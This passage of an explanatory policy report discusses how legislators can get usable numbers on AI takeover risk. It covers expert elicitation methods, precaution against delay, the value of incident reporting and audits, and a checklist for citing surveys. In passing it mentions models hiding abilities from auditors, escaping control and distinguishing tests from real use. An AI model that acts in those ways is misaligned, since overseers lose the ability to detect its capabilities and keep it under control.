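The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues comes closer to estimating the share of risk removed, since its participants thought pragmatic measures would roughly halve the danger from misaligned AI. But they judged an unspecified package of measures, so a legislator can't tell how much of the reduction would come from any one of them, such as incident reporting or audits.

### How regulators question experts

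Other regulators also need numbers that no experiment can provide in time, and some have formal methods for getting them from experts. The European Food Safety Authority published guidance on such methods in 2014. It separates the people who need the answer from those who run the exercise. The organisers first define the exact quantity they want to know, then decide what kinds of knowledge the question requires, look for people who have it and document how they chose them.

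The experts give ranges as well as a best estimate. The guidance describes three ways to combine their judgements. In the Sheffield method, experts write down their own ranges, discuss the differences with a facilitator and try to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, replaces the meeting with rounds of written answers. In Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the organisers give more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate and informative. Whichever method they choose, the organisers should record the experts' reasons and any important disagreements.

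In a 2014 paper on the use and abuse of expert elicitation, Granger Morgan, who has run many such exercises, also recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer should then ask how the true value could fall outside that range. Experts should also give numbers instead of words. When Morgan asked members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board what probability "likely" implied, their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

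Morgan also warns against automatically averaging the answers of experts who have different theories of how the world works. If half a panel sees AI as a tool and puts the chance of a takeover at 0.1%, and the other half sees it as an agent and puts the chance at 40%, the average is about 20%, which nobody on the panel believes. A legislature would learn more from seeing both figures and the reason for the gap.

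A panel like this needs to include the main serious points of view, but it doesn't have to be a random sample of the field. So 12 well-chosen people could be more useful to a committee than 500 questionnaires. The committee would still need a survey with a properly drawn sample to say what percentage of experts holds each view.

Careful interviewing can't give experts knowledge they don't have. Morgan argues that asking experts for forecasts makes sense only where they have a real basis for prediction, and that it shouldn't be a cheap substitute for research. Experts may have no such basis for predicting AI takeover, and it is hard to think of test questions for Cooke's method that would identify who understands the subject best.

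A panel would probably do better with narrower questions. It could estimate how often an outside auditor would notice that a model was hiding an ability, or how quickly a company could shut down copies of an escaped model. Researchers can test parts of the answers by experiment, and the results would help to supply the missing estimate of what share of the risk a measure would remove. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee that could commission this work in the United States.

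### Act, wait or find out more

Advocates of precaution argue that governments should act before they have proof, because there would be no second chance after a permanent loss of control. Sanders admits that the experts he quotes may be wrong, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry". In the Lords, Lord Hunt pointed to Britain's rule against experimenting on human embryos after 14 days. A committee proposed the rule when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and Britain had a settled framework before scientists could keep them alive for 14. But a limit in days is easy to apply, and nobody has an equally simple way to tell when an AI system has become too dangerous.

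Pausing AI development also carries risks. Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", partly because better systems could speed up medical breakthroughs. If a pause delayed a cancer treatment by five years, people would die who might have lived. A pause might also fail. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that he had concluded, after talking to colleagues at two British AI institutes, that a moratorium would be unenforceable. If only willing companies obeyed a ban, the most reckless developers could end up ahead.

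One argument for waiting is that early laws can be bad laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. For example, a rule based on computing power may miss the dangerous systems a few years later, which is presumably why SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on probabilities they can't justify.

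But the evidence might never come, or might come too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Waiting may not settle the experts' disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even one of the most informative questions was expected to narrow that disagreement only slightly by 2030.

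Legislators could also seek better information. Incident reports show what AI systems do after release, audits let outsiders check a company's claims, and whistleblower protection helps employees disclose what their company would rather keep private. People who disagree about AI takeover can support all three measures, because the measures also help with misuse and ordinary accidents.

Information can be valuable even if it doesn't reduce the risk directly, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a legislature thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. If it has to decide on the $500 billion measure now, it should use the average, 15%, and adopt the measure, for an expected net benefit of $250 billion. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would adopt the measure only at 25%, and the expected net benefit would rise to $375 billion. The information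 is therefore worth $125 billion. Even a reporting system with a 1% chance of revealing the right figure in time would be worth $1.25 billion.

This calculation assumes that the legislature would act on what it learned, which is the weak point of the approach. A government can collect incident reports for years without acting on them, and a reporting system may reassure people that somebody is in charge. A law could make inaction less likely by stating in advance which findings would trigger a hearing, an inspection or a halt to a model's release. Each source of information can also fail. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, auditors may depend on the companies for access and payment, and employees can't reveal a danger that nobody inside has recognised.

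### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Experts may know better than other people how likely a catastrophe is, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. A seriously ill person might accept more danger in return for faster medical research than a healthy person would, without either of them being wrong about AI.

Lord Strasburger said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Axios makes a similar comparison with planes and drugs, but notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The comparison is a reasonable way to ask how much risk people will tolerate, but it is misleading if it suggests that anyone has measured the danger from AI as engineers measure the failure rate of a jet engine. The risks also differ because people can choose not to fly but could not opt out of an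 AI takeover.

Opinion polls are more relevant here than surveys of researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of Americans in an Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

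Legislators can learn from these answers what the public cares about, but not how much economic growth or medical progress people would give up for more safety. The answers also aren't evidence of how large the danger is. Even a safety researcher's support for a pause is partly a judgement about which risks are worth taking, so a committee could ask expert witnesses to explain what they expect a policy to do before saying whether they would vote for it.

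### A checklist for citing a survey

A careful citation might read: "Before a 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders, 59 attendees who agreed to publish their answers gave a median chance of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause." Anyone who puts a survey into a bill or a speech should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who answered, and when? "AI researchers", "AI safety researchers" and "employees of AI companies" are different groups.
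2. How many people were invited, and how many answered this particular question? If nobody knows the response rate, say so.
3. What outcome did the question describe? Check whether it included disempowerment, human misuse of AI or causes other than AI, and whether its threshold matches the one in the bill.
4. Did the question have a deadline or a condition, such as companies proceeding without restrictions?
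5. Is the figure a median, a mean or the share of people above some level? Give the spread of answers as well.
6. Did other versions of the question produce different results? Don't quote only the most frightening or most comforting one.
7. Is there a newer survey?
8. Who supplied the figure, and has anyone in the office read the original question?
9. What evidence shows that the proposed measure would reduce the risk? The survey almost certainly doesn't provide it.
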